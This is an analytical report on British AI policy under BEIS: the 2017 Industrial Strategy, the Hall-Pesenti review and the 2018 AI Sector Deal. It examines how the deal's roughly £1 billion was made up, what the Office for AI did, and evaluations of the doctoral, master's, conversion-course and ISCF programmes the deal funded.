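# BEIS and UK AI policy: the 2018 AI Sector Deal and the Office for AI

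## What was BEIS, and how did it come to make AI policy?

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) was the British ministry for business, science and energy from July 2016 to February 2023. It took up AI as part of its work on industrial strategy, and its AI policy was mostly about growing the industry. In April 2018 BEIS and the digital ministry, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), published the AI Sector Deal, a package of almost £1 billion in government, industry and university commitments to artificial intelligence. The two departments set up a joint unit, the Office for AI, to deliver the deal, and they shared responsibility for AI policy until a new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), took it over in 2023.

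### The two departments

Theresa May created BEIS on 14 July 2016, the day after she became prime minister, by merging the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills with the Department of Energy and Climate Change. Foster (2016) reported in *New Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy swallows up DECC* that the business department's responsibilities for universities, further education and apprenticeships went to the Department for Education, and its trade and investment policy went to a new Department for International Trade. BEIS (2016) listed its responsibilities on its blog as business, industrial strategy, science and innovation, energy, and climate change.

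DCMS was responsible for telecoms and broadband, data protection law and day-to-day relations with the technology industry, and it added "Digital" to its name in July 2017. Machine learning fell under both departments, with research funding and industrial support in BEIS and the rules on data in DCMS. Much of the training of AI specialists fell under Education, because May had just moved universities and skills there. Foster recorded that the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies public administration, warned at the time that departmental reorganisations are costly and rarely achieve their aims.

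The words "Industrial Strategy" in the new department's name marked a change of approach. The previous business secretary, Sajid Javid, told the Financial Times that he did not much like the two words together, according to *Industrial strategy in the UK* (Mahmood, Hutton and Pickett, 2025), a briefing for members of parliament. May supported industrial strategy and set up a cabinet committee with ten secretaries of state to promote it.

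Greg Clark, who served from 2016 to 2019, was the business secretary who mattered most for AI. He led the Industrial Strategy and signed the AI Sector Deal, which Matt Hancock signed for DCMS. Kwasi Kwarteng took over BEIS in January 2021 and scrapped the strategy two months later.

### The Industrial Strategy and the AI Grand Challenge

The government published its strategy on 27 November 2017, with the aim of raising British productivity. Mahmood and colleagues distinguish three layers in the plan. The first consisted of policies for the whole economy, under five headings: ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places. The second was a set of agreements with particular industries, called Sector Deals. The third was four "Grand Challenges", long-term changes in which ministers thought Britain could lead: AI and the data economy, clean growth, the future of mobility, and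 the ageing society.

In the UK government's *Industrial Strategy* (2017), ministers described AI both as a new industry in its own right and as a general purpose technology, meaning one that changes how many other industries work. Those two descriptions lead to different policies. If AI is an industry, the state should help AI companies find staff, data and investors. If it is a general purpose technology, most of the gain comes when hospitals, builders and insurers use it, and the location of the company that wrote the software matters less. Ministers wanted both. They set four priorities for the Grand Challenge:

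- making Britain a global centre for AI and data-driven innovation
- helping other sectors to raise their productivity with AI
- leading the world in the safe and ethical use of data
- giving people the skills for the jobs that would follow

The economic case rested on thin evidence. Ministers cited one estimate that AI could add £232 billion to the British economy by 2030. The UK government's later *Introduction to sector deals* presented the same estimate as certain, saying that AI "will add" that sum. Ministers also cited a finding of 80,000 net new jobs a year, but it came from a study of digital technologies in general, in a population merely similar in size to Britain's. Neither figure was an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

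Each Grand Challenge was to have "missions", specific problems with concrete goals, so that officials could monitor progress and change course. The AI mission was to use data and AI to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030. It had a deadline but no numerical target. The clean growth mission had a measurable target, which was to at least halve the energy use of new buildings by 2030.

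The strategy as a whole drew heavy criticism, most of which Mahmood and colleagues collect. The Industrial Strategy Council, an independent group appointed by the government to assess progress, calculated in 2020 that ministers had set aside £45 billion, about 2% of GDP. Some £37 billion of this was for housing, transport, digital, and research and development. Most of the strategy's 142 policies had very little or no funding. AI fared better than many other areas because it could draw on the research budget. In March 2021 Kwarteng told the Commons that the strategy was "a pudding without a theme" and replaced it with a Treasury-led Plan for Growth. The government disbanded the Council the same year, but the Office for AI, which the strategy had produced, continued to operate.

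### What a Sector Deal was

A Sector Deal was a published agreement in which the government and an industry each listed what they would do and fund. Ministers proposed the deals in a January 2017 consultation paper. An industry could negotiate one if it organised itself "under clear leadership" and made a persuasive case. Deals were optional and had no deadline. According to Mahmood and colleagues, they had three main elements: a council of government, industry and outside experts; a research fund for which applicants competed; and measures on skills. The government eventually agreed ten deals, for industries ranging from nuclear power to tourism. The AI deal was among the first four, alongside those for life sciences, construction and car making.

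The model came from industries that already had a body to negotiate for them. Car makers had worked with government through the Auto Council for a decade, and builders had the Construction Leadership Council. AI had no equivalent. Its firms ranged from Google's DeepMind to start-ups with a handful of staff, and many of the organisations that mattered were universities. So the AI deal had to create the kind of council that other industries had before their deals. In the meantime, an independent review served as the industry's side of the negotiation.

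### The Hall-Pesenti review

That review was *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. The government commissioned it through the Digital Strategy, a DCMS paper of March 2017. The reviewers were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist from Southampton (UK government, 2017), and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. They presented their proposals on 15 October. By the time the deal appeared, Pesenti had become Facebook's vice president for AI. He and Hall signed the deal's foreword alongside Clark and Hancock.

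Hall and Pesenti thought Britain was good at AI but could lose its advantage. Worldwide venture capital investment in AI had grown by 57% a year between 2010 and 2016, by their figures, and demand for specialists was rising fast. They saw four obstacles. Too few people had the skills. Developers could not get the data they needed to train machine learning systems, especially when private companies held it. Institutions also needed strengthening; the Alan Turing Institute, the country's centre for data science, was still a partnership of five universities. Ordinary businesses and public bodies were not adopting the technology widely enough.

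The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 recommendations in four groups. The numbering below continues from one group to the next.

| Aim | Numbers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 1–3 | "Data trusts" for sharing data; machine-readable publication of data from publicly funded research; a default right to mine published research |
| Skills | 4–9 | An industry-funded master's programme, starting with 300 students; at least 200 extra PhD places, growing each year; one-year conversion degrees; online courses; Turing AI Fellowships to attract researchers from abroad; a more diverse workforce |
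| Research | 10–12 | The Turing Institute as national institute for AI; simpler university rules on licensing and spin-out companies; coordinated demand for computing capacity |
| Uptake | 13–18 | An AI Council; a framework for explaining AI decisions; export support; guidance for businesses; a programme for the public sector; AI in publicly funded research challenges |

Data trusts were the most novel proposal. A hospital or retailer may hold records that an AI developer could use, but have no safe way to share them and no assurance of getting anything in return. Hall and Pesenti proposed ready-made frameworks and agreements that would set out each side's rights and duties, so that the parties would not have to negotiate every exchange from scratch. They made only one recommendation on computing power, which has since become one of the main costs of building advanced AI. They recommended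 that research bodies coordinate their demand and negotiate together, but did not specify an amount to spend on new machines.

Clark's department could not have carried out this list alone. Industry was to pay for the master's students, universities had to design the courses and change their licensing rules, and an independent regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had to help write the framework on explanation. A deal with commitments from each party suited such a programme better than an ordinary spending announcement.

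The government replied within six weeks, in the Industrial Strategy. It accepted the recommendation on PhD places, with £45 million to add at least 200 a year by 2020-21, and promised to make the Turing Institute the national centre. It was more cautious about the master's programme. Hall and Pesenti had asked for a first intake of 300, but the government spoke of "over 200 places". It also accepted the AI Council and added a government Office for AI to support it, which was not among the 18 recommendations.

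### Growth in one place, ethics in another

Hall and Pesenti were asked to work out how to grow an industry, and their 18 recommendations reflect that. None addresses what AI developers should be forbidden to do. The one that comes closest to regulating AI, the framework for explaining automated decisions, is grouped with the recommendations on uptake. The reasoning is that people will use systems they can understand and hold to account.

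Ministers gave a separate organisation, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, £9 million to review existing governance and advise the government on safe and ethical uses of data, including AI. The Centre could only advise, so ministers kept the power to act on its findings. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, Clark and the other signatories described the Centre as "in addition to" the deal. There is a fair case for this separation, since a unit whose job is to promote an industry is poorly placed to judge it. The drawback was that the people spending money on AI and the people thinking about its harms worked in different organisations from the start.

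### Powers outside the Office for AI

The Office for AI never held most of the government's practical powers over AI. Many of them lay elsewhere in BEIS or in bodies attached to it:

- **Research money** went through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which BEIS sponsored.
- **Copyright** belonged to the Intellectual Property Office, a BEIS agency. It sought views on AI in 2020 and consulted again in 2021-22 on text and data mining, the copying of works so that software can analyse them. In June 2022 the government proposed to allow such copying for any purpose, which went well beyond the right to mine published research that Hall and Pesenti had wanted. It dropped the plan in early 2023, after the creative industries objected.
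- **Competition** was for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which BEIS sponsored but which reached its decisions independently.
- **Measurement** was the work of the National Physical Laboratory, which BEIS owned.
- **Takeovers** came under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force from 4 January 2022, which let the business secretary block or unwind deals on security grounds. Regulations under the Act name AI as one of 17 sensitive areas in which buyers must notify the government first.

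Before that Act took effect, another ministry could hold the power to intervene, as Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm showed. Arm, in Cambridge, designs the chip technology inside most smartphones, and ministers had named its microchips in the Industrial Strategy as one of Britain's AI strengths. In September 2020 Nvidia, the American company whose processors train most large AI models, announced that it would buy Arm for about $40 billion. The CMA (2021) invited comments the following January and explained that the law let it consider only competition, not the effect on jobs or industrial strategy, and that national security was a matter for ministers.

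The digital secretary, rather than the business secretary, intervened. Oliver Dowden of DCMS issued a public interest intervention notice on national security grounds on 19 April 2021. In July, the CMA reported to DCMS that the purchase could substantially reduce competition in the markets for data centres, connected devices, cars and gaming. On 16 November, Dowden's successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered a second, in-depth investigation.

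Dorries was using the Enterprise Act 2002, which let a minister intervene on four public interest grounds. The UK government's *Digital Secretary asks CMA to carry out further investigation into NVIDIA’s takeover* lists them as national security, media plurality, financial stability and public health emergencies. The list also omits industrial strategy, the concern BEIS was named for. So neither the CMA nor the minister could have stopped the sale merely because Arm was valuable to British industry.

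The new security Act came into force seven weeks later, but this case stayed under the old law and therefore with DCMS. Nvidia gave up the purchase before anyone had to make the final decision, and the CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry* ended on 8 February 2022, almost three months before its report was due.

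## What did the AI Sector Deal promise, and who was to pay?

Greg Clark and Matt Hancock launched the AI Sector Deal at Imperial College London on 26 April 2018. The "£1 billion" was a rounded total of some of the programmes and investments listed in the deal. Johns's *UK launches £1bn AI fund at Imperial College London* described the deal as a fund, but no single body held the money and nobody could apply to it.

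### The headline figure

In the deal's summary, the UK government said that it, industry and universities would provide up to £603 million in "newly allocated funding", and that up to £342 million more would come "from within existing budgets". About 36% of the total of up to £945 million was therefore already in a budget.

How much of the new money was public? In the UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), the press release for the launch, ministers put new government funding for AI research at "more than £300 million" and new private investment at "almost £300 million". Lord Ashton, a DCMS minister, gave a fuller breakdown in the House of Lords that day. His answer is in the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018), a website that republishes parliamentary records:

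| Where the money came from | Amount | Share of £945 million |
|---|---|---|
| New government money | about £300 million | 32% |
| New money from "industry and the sector" | £303 million | 32% |
| Existing spending, some of it moved from other uses | £342 million | 36% |

Bloomberg's *U.K. Unveils $1.4 Billion Drive Into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave much the same split, with the existing money rounded up to £400 million. New public money therefore made up less than a third of the advertised sum.

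Ashton's figures differ slightly from the press release, possibly because of a supercomputer at Cambridge. Ashton counted £10 million for it as Cambridge's contribution, but according to the deal, the university shared the project with two public research councils, so some of that money came from the government. Without the £10 million, the £303 million falls to £293 million, which fits the press release's "almost £300 million".

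Ministers counted two larger sums separately: £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles, and the £1.7 billion announced by then for the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund (ISCF). The ISCF provided UKRI money for joint projects with business, on condition that industry contributed too. This money overlapped with the deal's, because two of the deal's own programmes drew on the ISCF. The government had said in September 2017 that it would pay for sector deals through this fund and not with separate money (Research Professional News, *Government responds to science committee proposals*, 2017).

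The £945 million total also has no time period. Some spending had begun years earlier and some would run to 2025, so nobody can convert the total into an annual figure. A peer asked BEIS in a written question how much it would invest in the AI Grand Challenge over five years, and how much of that would go on AI itself. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Lord Henley repeated the headline figures from the press release but gave no five-year sum.

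### Where the public money was to go

Six programmes in the deal were clearly about AI or robotics and had a stated amount of public funding. Most of the money was to pass through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds most AI research.

| Programme | Public money | Industry or partner money |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC research in data science and AI | £300 million | none stated |
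| Centres for Doctoral Training | £100 million | an estimated £60 million |
| Robotics and AI in extreme environments (ISCF) | £93 million | £69 million |
| 159 EPSRC grants in AI technologies | £83 million | none stated |
| Alan Turing Institute | £42 million | £30 million |
| AI in services such as law and insurance (ISCF) | up to £20 million | up to £12 million |

The first line probably accounts for nearly all the new government money. FE News' *TECH SECTOR BACKS BRITISH #AI INDUSTRY WITH MULTI MILLION POUND INVESTMENT* (2018), a fuller copy of the press release, includes EPSRC's commitment of £300 million to new research projects that would complement the doctoral centres. Computer Weekly's *Government promises £300m extra funding as part of £1bn AI sector deal* also identified this as the government's new £300 million. If so, the new public spending was mainly for university research,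 chosen and funded by a research council in its usual way.

The extreme environments programme was for machines that could work in place of people offshore, in nuclear plants, in space and in deep mines. The services programme in the table was not yet certain, because the Treasury still had to approve its business case.

Other lines in the deal covered money already in use. The European Commission's *United Kingdom AI Strategy Report* dates the Turing Institute's £42 million to 2015–2020, a period that began before BEIS existed. The 159 grants were a snapshot of EPSRC's portfolio in one research area, where the Commission counted 179 grants worth £157 million. Those grants may also overlap with the £300 million for "data science and AI", since the deal doesn't explain how the two relate.

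The six public sums add up to £638 million, close to the total of about £642 million for new and existing government money in Ashton's figures. Officials may have built the total roughly this way, or the match may be chance; the deal has no table that would settle the question. If officials did use this method, they left out the £20 million GovTech Fund for technology in public services, £21 million for the start-up network Tech Nation, and £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, although ministers promoted all three alongside the deal.

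Much bigger sums appear among the "key commitments", but they were not specifically for AI. The £406 million for skills was for maths, digital and technical education in general, including training for up to 8,000 computer science teachers. The "over £1 billion" for digital infrastructure was for 5G and full-fibre broadband. Both could eventually help AI companies, but also almost every other business. Together they exceed £945 million, so they cannot both have been in the headline total. A £2.5 billion investment fund at the state-owned British Business Bank was also not specifically for AI. When the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked whether the fund was only for AI, the digital minister Margot James answered that it was for technology start-ups and growing firms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018).

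### What industry promised

The firmest industry commitments were matched funding, in which companies pay part of the cost of a programme that the state also supports. Three had stated amounts: £69 million for extreme environments, £12 million for services and £60 million for doctoral training. Together they came to £141 million against £213 million of public money, or about 66p from industry for each pound from the taxpayer. But the UK government called the £12 million "anticipated" and the £60 million "estimated".

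This leaves £162 million of Ashton's £303 million to account for. The main candidates are two foreign venture capital firms. Global Brain, from Japan, planned to open a European headquarters in Britain and invest £35 million in British start-ups over five years, with interests in blockchain and robotics as well as AI. Chrysalix, from Vancouver, was also to set up a European headquarters, and the press release put its investment at "up to £110 million". According to the deal, Chrysalix expected to invest 40 to 60% of a $250 million fund through its European base. That was roughly £70 million to £107 million at the exchange rate of the day, so ministers had quoted the top of the range. Chrysalix did not commit in either document to putting all of it into British companies.

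The matched funding, Global Brain, Chrysalix at its maximum and the Cambridge supercomputer add up to £296 million, which is close to the total. But the deal also included £29 million from BT for a research centre with Ulster University, £38 million from the chip materials firm IQE in Cardiff and £30 million from the Turing Institute's partners, which bring the sum to £393 million. Officials must have counted only some of these investments, and they did not publish which ones.

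Ministers also did not publish what most companies had agreed to pay. Vanian (2018), in *United Kingdom Plans $1.3 Billion Artificial Intelligence Push*, noted that the government had not disclosed how much each firm would invest, referring to a group that included Microsoft, IBM, McKinsey and Pfizer. Ministers credited more than 50 organisations with contributing "to the development of" the deal, which could mean giving advice.

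The rest of the industry side was mostly a list of corporate news. Google was building a London headquarters for 7,000 staff. Amazon had raised its British workforce to 24,000 and planned two more warehouses with robots. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had new products to sell. The document gives no evidence that any of this had what economists call additionality, meaning that it would not have happened without the deal. Amazon's hiring had taken place the year before. Feldman (2018), in *UK Commits a Billion Pounds to AI Development*, observed the day after the launch that some of the investment was "already happening organically". He also thought the "new" Cambridge supercomputer was almost certainly Wilkes2, a machine the university already had, in which case only the access for companies was new.

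### The targets

The deal had few targets that anyone could check by counting:

- **PhDs:** at least 1,000 government-supported places "at any one time" by 2025, with an extra 200 studentships a year by 2020-21 as a step towards it
- **Master's degrees:** an initial 200 students a year on courses with a built-in internship, paid for by industry
- **Fellowships:** an initial group of 10 Turing AI Fellows
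- **Visas:** 2,000 "exceptional talent" visas a year, double the previous number, shared with the arts, engineering and the rest of science

Ministers worded the PhD target inconsistently. In the deal, the target was the number of places existing at any one time, so 250 new students a year would be enough to keep 1,000 places filled if a doctorate takes four years. The press release referred to "1,000 new government funded AI PhDs", which sounds like 1,000 additional people in total. James told the Commons that there would be 200 additional PhDs by 2021, while Ashton, reading the same statement in the Lords, said 200 a year. The difference affects how to judge the result, because a government can reach 1,000 places partly with students it was already funding. The closest figure to a baseline in the deal is just under 400 enrolments on AI doctorates in 2015.

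For master's courses, at least, the country had enough applicants but too few places. One university had told the government that it turned down 13 viable candidates for each place it could offer. The plan relied on employers to pay for more places.

The deal set no numerical target or budget for data trusts, the data-sharing agreements that Hall and Pesenti had proposed. The government promised only to "explore" them with industry, though Ashton committed it in the Lords to having pilots in place by the end of 2018.

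### Who would check

The deal scheduled the AI Council, the Office for AI and an interim Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to start work in the second quarter of 2018, with an annual review due in the first quarter of 2019. The Office was to carry out the deal and report to the Council. Ministers would question the Office in "challenge sessions", and the government's Industrial Strategy team would press it on deadlines and results.

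The government announced the spending before deciding how to measure success. It left that decision to the Office for AI, a new unit that was also responsible for delivery. An "early role" for the Office was to agree a plan for each part of the deal, "including agreed success metrics". The deal also set no penalty for a company that invested less than it had indicated. The government published the first annual review in May 2019, somewhat late. The review listed achievements but included no success metrics and did not state how much industry had paid.

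### How people received it

Business groups welcomed the deal. Tom Thackray, the CBI's innovation director, said in a statement carried by WiredGov (*Sector deal will pave the way for UK to lead on AI*) that it "paves the way for the UK to lead" on AI. Antony Walker of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, called it "a clear blueprint" but added that success would depend on AI companies being deeply engaged. His comments appeared in the government's press release, so they are weak evidence of what the industry thought.

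Politicians mostly argued about the money. In the Commons debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, Byrne complained that the deal contained no new money, only cash already earmarked for research councils, and that the sum fell far short of the £1 billion he said President Macron had just announced for AI in France. Drew Hendry of the Scottish National Party agreed that nothing was new. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had just reported on AI, welcomed the deal but saw it as "a packaging up for the sector" of promises from the Industrial Strategy, the Hall-Pesenti review and the last Budget. Ashton gave the breakdown in reply to a question from Clement-Jones.

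Clement-Jones's description was more accurate. Byrne's "no new money" does not fit Ashton's £300 million, but money that is "newly allocated" may not be new. The government had already announced that public research spending would rise from around £9.5 billion to £12.5 billion a year by 2021-22, and the £300 million was most likely part of that increase, now assigned to AI. The extra 200 PhD places a year had also been government policy since November.

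The trade press had similar doubts. UKAuthority, which covers technology in the public sector, noted that the deal repeated several earlier announcements. Davies (2018), in *UK Gov puffs out chest with £1bn AI deal*, found the deal promising but feared "another lump sum of imaginary funds". Feldman supported the investment but thought it unlikely to make Britain dominant in AI, because American and Chinese companies were ahead.

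Other critics thought the plans were too small or that other government policies undermined them. Clement-Jones called 200 extra PhDs "the absolute bare minimum" and warned that Brexit was already driving away skilled Europeans. The Lords committee had wanted machine learning added to the list of shortage occupations for ordinary work visas, which would have helped many more people than the exceptional talent route. In the Commons, Labour's Clive Efford asked what would happen to workers whose jobs AI replaced. James replied that new jobs would come and the government would retrain people.

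Britain's trade commissioner for North America, Antony Phillipson, conceded to Bloomberg that the country could not match China's funding, but he thought it could lead on ethics, safety and regulation. Emma Kendrew of the consultancy Accenture called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation one of the most significant parts of the announcement. The Centre's £9 million was about 1% of the headline figure.

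Some doubts about the money remained in March 2019, when the Commons committee that scrutinised BEIS called on ministers to meet the funding commitments in all ten sector deals, as Research Professional News reported.

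## What did the money buy?

BEIS distributed most of its research money through UKRI, which divided the science budget among seven research councils and two other bodies. One of the councils, EPSRC, invited universities to compete for grants and asked other researchers to judge the proposals. Ministers could decide how much to spend and on what broad subject, but they did not pick the winning projects.

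The ISCF gave ministers more influence. UKRI and its industry partners set up 23 "challenges" under it, according to SQW's *Evaluation of UKRI Data to Early Diagnosis and Precision Medicine Challenge*. Each had its own goal and budget, and companies bid for grants alongside universities. Large programmes also needed a minister's approval. For example, Research Live's *UKRI announces AI training scheme* reported that a later round of AI doctoral centres could go ahead only if BEIS and the Treasury approved the business case.

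Two skills programmes ran outside UKRI. DCMS paid the Institute of Coding, a network of universities and employers, to find companies that would sponsor master's students. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, ran a programme of conversion courses.

These bodies commissioned outside evaluations of several of their programmes, so some of the spending has measured results. None of the evaluations discussed below covers the deal's biggest AI item, EPSRC's £300 million for data science and AI research, and the evidence is much better for the smaller items.

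### Doctorates and fellowships

In February 2019 the government named 16 Centres for Doctoral Training in AI, at 14 universities. Each centre takes in a group of students every year and has a theme, such as environmental risk at Cambridge or safe and trusted AI at King's College London. UKRI paid £100 million, project partners contributed £78 million and the universities £23 million, according to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*. The partners contributed more than the £60 million estimated in the deal, but they included the NHS as well as firms such as Google and Rolls-Royce, so some of the £78 million may also have been public money.

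Ministers described the result as "1,000 new PhDs over five years" in the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), while UKRI expected to train around 1,000 students over eight years. Both descriptions fit five yearly intakes of 200 students, the first starting in autumn 2019 and the last finishing in 2027. But if each doctorate takes four years, those intakes fill only about 800 places at once, short of the deal's target of 1,000 *at any one time*, unless the government also counted AI students it funded in other ways.

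The number of students who enrolled is less clear. In December 2023, a peer asked how many of the 1,000 places the government had created. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Viscount Camrose treated all 1,000 as created in his reply and said that the last group had begun its studies. He did not say how many people had enrolled, dropped out or graduated.

Camrose also said that a second round of 12 centres, for which UKRI was paying £117 million, would produce another 1,000 PhDs. Four months later, the UK government (2024) told a parliamentary committee in a letter that it expected the two rounds together to support "up to 1,900 students". If the first round filled its 1,000 places, the second will train about 900, costing UKRI roughly £130,000 each, up from £100,000 in the first round.

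The Turing AI Fellowships had a budget of £46 million. The Alan Turing Institute ran the first group in 2019. UKRI then added Acceleration Fellowships for high-potential researchers and World-Leading Researcher Fellowships for established ones, according to the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. Research Professional News' *Fellowships aim to have transformative effect on international AI research and innovation* reports that the first five senior fellows received £18 million from the government and £15.7 million from industry. UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows* reports that UKRI put £15 million into three more. Public funding for these eight senior fellows averaged about £4 million each.

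Hall and Pesenti wanted the fellowships to attract researchers from abroad. By the time UKRI ran the senior strand, its purpose was to "retain and recruit" researchers. This makes success harder to judge, because a professor who stays in Britain counts as retained whether or not they would have left, and the sums and the names of the fellows do not show who would have left without a fellowship.

### Master's degrees paid for by industry

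The industry-funded master's programme was the clearest test of whether companies would pay for AI training. Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues at the consultancy Ecorys assessed it in *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme* (2022). The Institute of Coding, as broker, introduced willing companies to universities, and the companies then paid students directly or offered them work placements. The Institute received three yearly grants for this role, totalling £394,000.

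The government's business case aimed for 200 places in the first year and about £5 million from industry. After three years the programme had 125 places and an estimated £1.3 million, or roughly £10,000 per place instead of the planned £25,000. One reason may be that 61 of the 107 places companies agreed to support in the first two years were work placements without a scholarship.

Some of the 125 places would probably have existed anyway. In the first year, one company supplied 20 of the 55 places, all for its own employees, by bringing an existing arrangement with a university under the programme's name. The Institute of Coding contacted 442 companies, and 19 took part. Eight of those 19 came through the Office for AI, which already knew many large firms.

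Companies were reluctant to pay because they had no guarantee that a student would work for them afterwards. Several preferred apprenticeships, because large employers already pay a compulsory levy towards them and apprentices are employees from the start. The pandemic made firms even more cautious. The programme's design also contributed to the shortfall. Officials left the target of 200 out of the Institute of Coding's grant agreement and explicitly excluded sales and marketing from the Institute's work. Companies and universities later told the evaluators that few people had heard of the scheme.

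The evaluation has serious limits. Campbell-Jack and colleagues interviewed 23 people, nine of whom were policy officials or members of the project team. They sent a survey to all 442 companies and got 12 replies. They could not verify the £1.3 million, because the money never passed through the Institute of Coding and nobody kept exact records. Nobody collected data on the students, so there is no way to tell how many finished their degrees or took jobs in AI.

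The UK government's *IMAI Evaluation Cover Letter* (2022) presented the results more favourably, stating that the programme had "successfully leveraged £3.3 of industry funding" for every £1 of public money. The arithmetic is right, since the £1.3 million from industry is 3.3 times the £394,000 of public money. But "leveraged" implies that the public money caused the private spending. Excluding only the 20 places for one company's existing staff, valued at the average, lowers the figure to about £2.80. Officials admitted in the letter that they had set the targets "relatively high" and collected too little data.

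### Conversion courses

Far more students came through conversion courses, which are one-year master's degrees for graduates of other subjects. DCMS, BEIS and the Office for AI funded the courses, according to the Office for Students' *New analysis shows postgraduate courses are increasing diversity in AI and data science*. Mellors-Bourne (2024), of the Careers Research and Advisory Centre (CRAC), evaluated the first phase, which cost £13.5 million. Of this, £3.5 million helped universities develop courses and £10 million was for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each.

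This phase produced a large expansion of teaching for the public money spent. Universities enrolled 7,604 students, against a target of 2,500, and awarded 952 scholarships, so about seven in eight students did not receive one. Over 30 of the 37 courses were entirely new, and by the second year they accounted for 24% of everyone starting a master's-level course in AI or data science in Britain.

Much of the demand came from abroad. British residents made up 56% of the first year's intake and 14% of the third's. On those percentages, their number fell from roughly 780 to 510 while total enrolments more than doubled. International students pay higher fees, and some universities earned enough from the courses to put up new buildings. But the government's stated aim was to add 2,500 skilled people to the British AI and data workforce, and meeting that aim depends on how many overseas graduates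 stay.

Early evidence on jobs is encouraging but limited. Mellors-Bourne received 265 survey replies from graduates two months after their courses ended. Of the respondents, 45% had a new job and 8% had started a doctorate. Most of the new jobs related directly to the course, and many international students had found theirs in Britain. Graduates who had found a job or started a doctorate may have been more likely to reply.

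The second phase was mainly about who took the courses. The government announced £23 million for 2,000 scholarships, as ITPro's *UK gov funnels a further £23 million into AI scholarships* reported, but the programme funded at most 1,635. Universities awarded 1,578 of them. CRAC's *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026) counts at least 8,710 enrolments in this phase and 16,314 over both. CRAC also compared the 2023-24 students with those on similar courses outside the programme:

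| Share of students who were | With a scholarship | Without one, same courses | Similar courses outside the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Disabled | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (UK residents only) | 37% | 15% | 14% |

The students without scholarships look much like those on courses elsewhere, so the scholarships account for nearly all of the gain in diversity. The government stopped paying for them after the 2024-25 intake. Most universities expect to continue the courses but offer very few scholarships, so the gain will probably shrink.

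Companies were no keener to pay in the second phase, although officials wrote in the 2022 letter that they had learned from the master's programme how to attract industry funding and had applied those lessons. CRAC found that companies mostly helped with mentoring and placements. They pledged only a few scholarships, and the number fell in the final year.

### Robots, lawyers and hospitals

For the ISCF programmes, evaluators could often compare companies that won grants with companies that applied unsuccessfully. This gives some idea of what would not have happened without the grants, but it is imperfect because UKRI's assessors were trying to choose the best bids, so the winners may have been stronger firms from the start.

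The deal's programme for robots in extreme environments grew from £93 million to about £112 million, partly through extra grants during the pandemic. Partners, mainly businesses, added £87 million in cash and in kind, against the £69 million promised. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023) gives these results for the main programme:

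| Measure | Grant winners | Unsuccessful applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness | up one level | no change |
| Average yearly R&D spending in the field | fell from £2.66 million to £1.48 million | fell from £2.02 million to £0.68 million |
| Average annual turnover | fell by £0.9 million | fell by £0.8 million |
| Private equity investment since 2018 | just over £1 billion | £85 million |

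Technology readiness is a nine-step scale from a basic scientific principle to a product on sale. A typical project moved from planning a proof of concept to demonstrating it at a test site. This was progress, but still several steps from a sale. The programme seems to have protected research spending while investment in robotics was falling. It had no visible effect on turnover, and few customers were using the robots.

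Technopolis and Ipsos MORI put much of the slow adoption down to the customers. Nuclear, offshore and space operators are few and have good reason to avoid risk. The biggest commercial success came outside these sectors, when Wootzano, whose robots pack fruit and vegetables, won a £300 million deal. The evaluators thought the deal could be attributed to the programme, but their survey did not capture it, so it is missing from the turnover figures.

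The programme for AI in law, accountancy and insurance was much smaller, at £22 million including running costs, and closer to the market. *ISCF Next Generation Services Evaluation* (Glass, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2022) found that a typical project rose three steps on the readiness scale and that about a sixth reached commercial release. Median research spending among successful applicants rose from £100,000 to £605,000 a year, compared with a rise from £76,000 to £110,000 among unsuccessful applicants, about half of whom dropped their projects. Some of the software may have gone on sale within four years because software for a law firm doesn't need a test site or approval from a nuclear regulator.

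Glass and colleagues also estimated that the programme would produce £203 million in extra turnover, or about £6 for every £1 that the government and participants put in. They reached this figure in three steps:

1. They asked companies how much income they expected from their projects, and for how many years. From 41 replies they calculated that each £1 of grant went with £18 of expected turnover.
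2. They multiplied this by the £19.8 million in grants.
3. They kept 57% of the result, because 57% of grant winners said they would not have gone ahead without the money.

The £203 million is better read as a measure of the companies' optimism, because the £18 used in the first step comes from their own forecasts, some of them stretching 15 years ahead. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have overestimated. They also cite an analysis of earlier government AI grants, which found that the grants increased employment but had no statistically significant effect on turnover, at least in the first five years or so.

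Ministers had expected £141 million in matched funding across these two programmes and the doctoral centres, and the reported total is about £175 million. Only the services programme fell short, with £9.4 million against "up to £12 million". Partners therefore kept the firmest promises in the deal, although some of their contributions were in kind and some may have come from public bodies.

A third ISCF programme, worth £210 million, dealt with health data and early diagnosis. It paid for five centres that developed AI to read medical scans and tissue samples. SQW's *Evaluation of the Data to Early Diagnosis and Precision Medicine Challenge* (2023) counts 18 finished AI tools and 51 more in development. Mia, which helps to read breast screening images, is among the most advanced. Few of the tools were widely used in hospitals, and SQW found insufficient evidence that the programme had made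 the companies involved grow faster.

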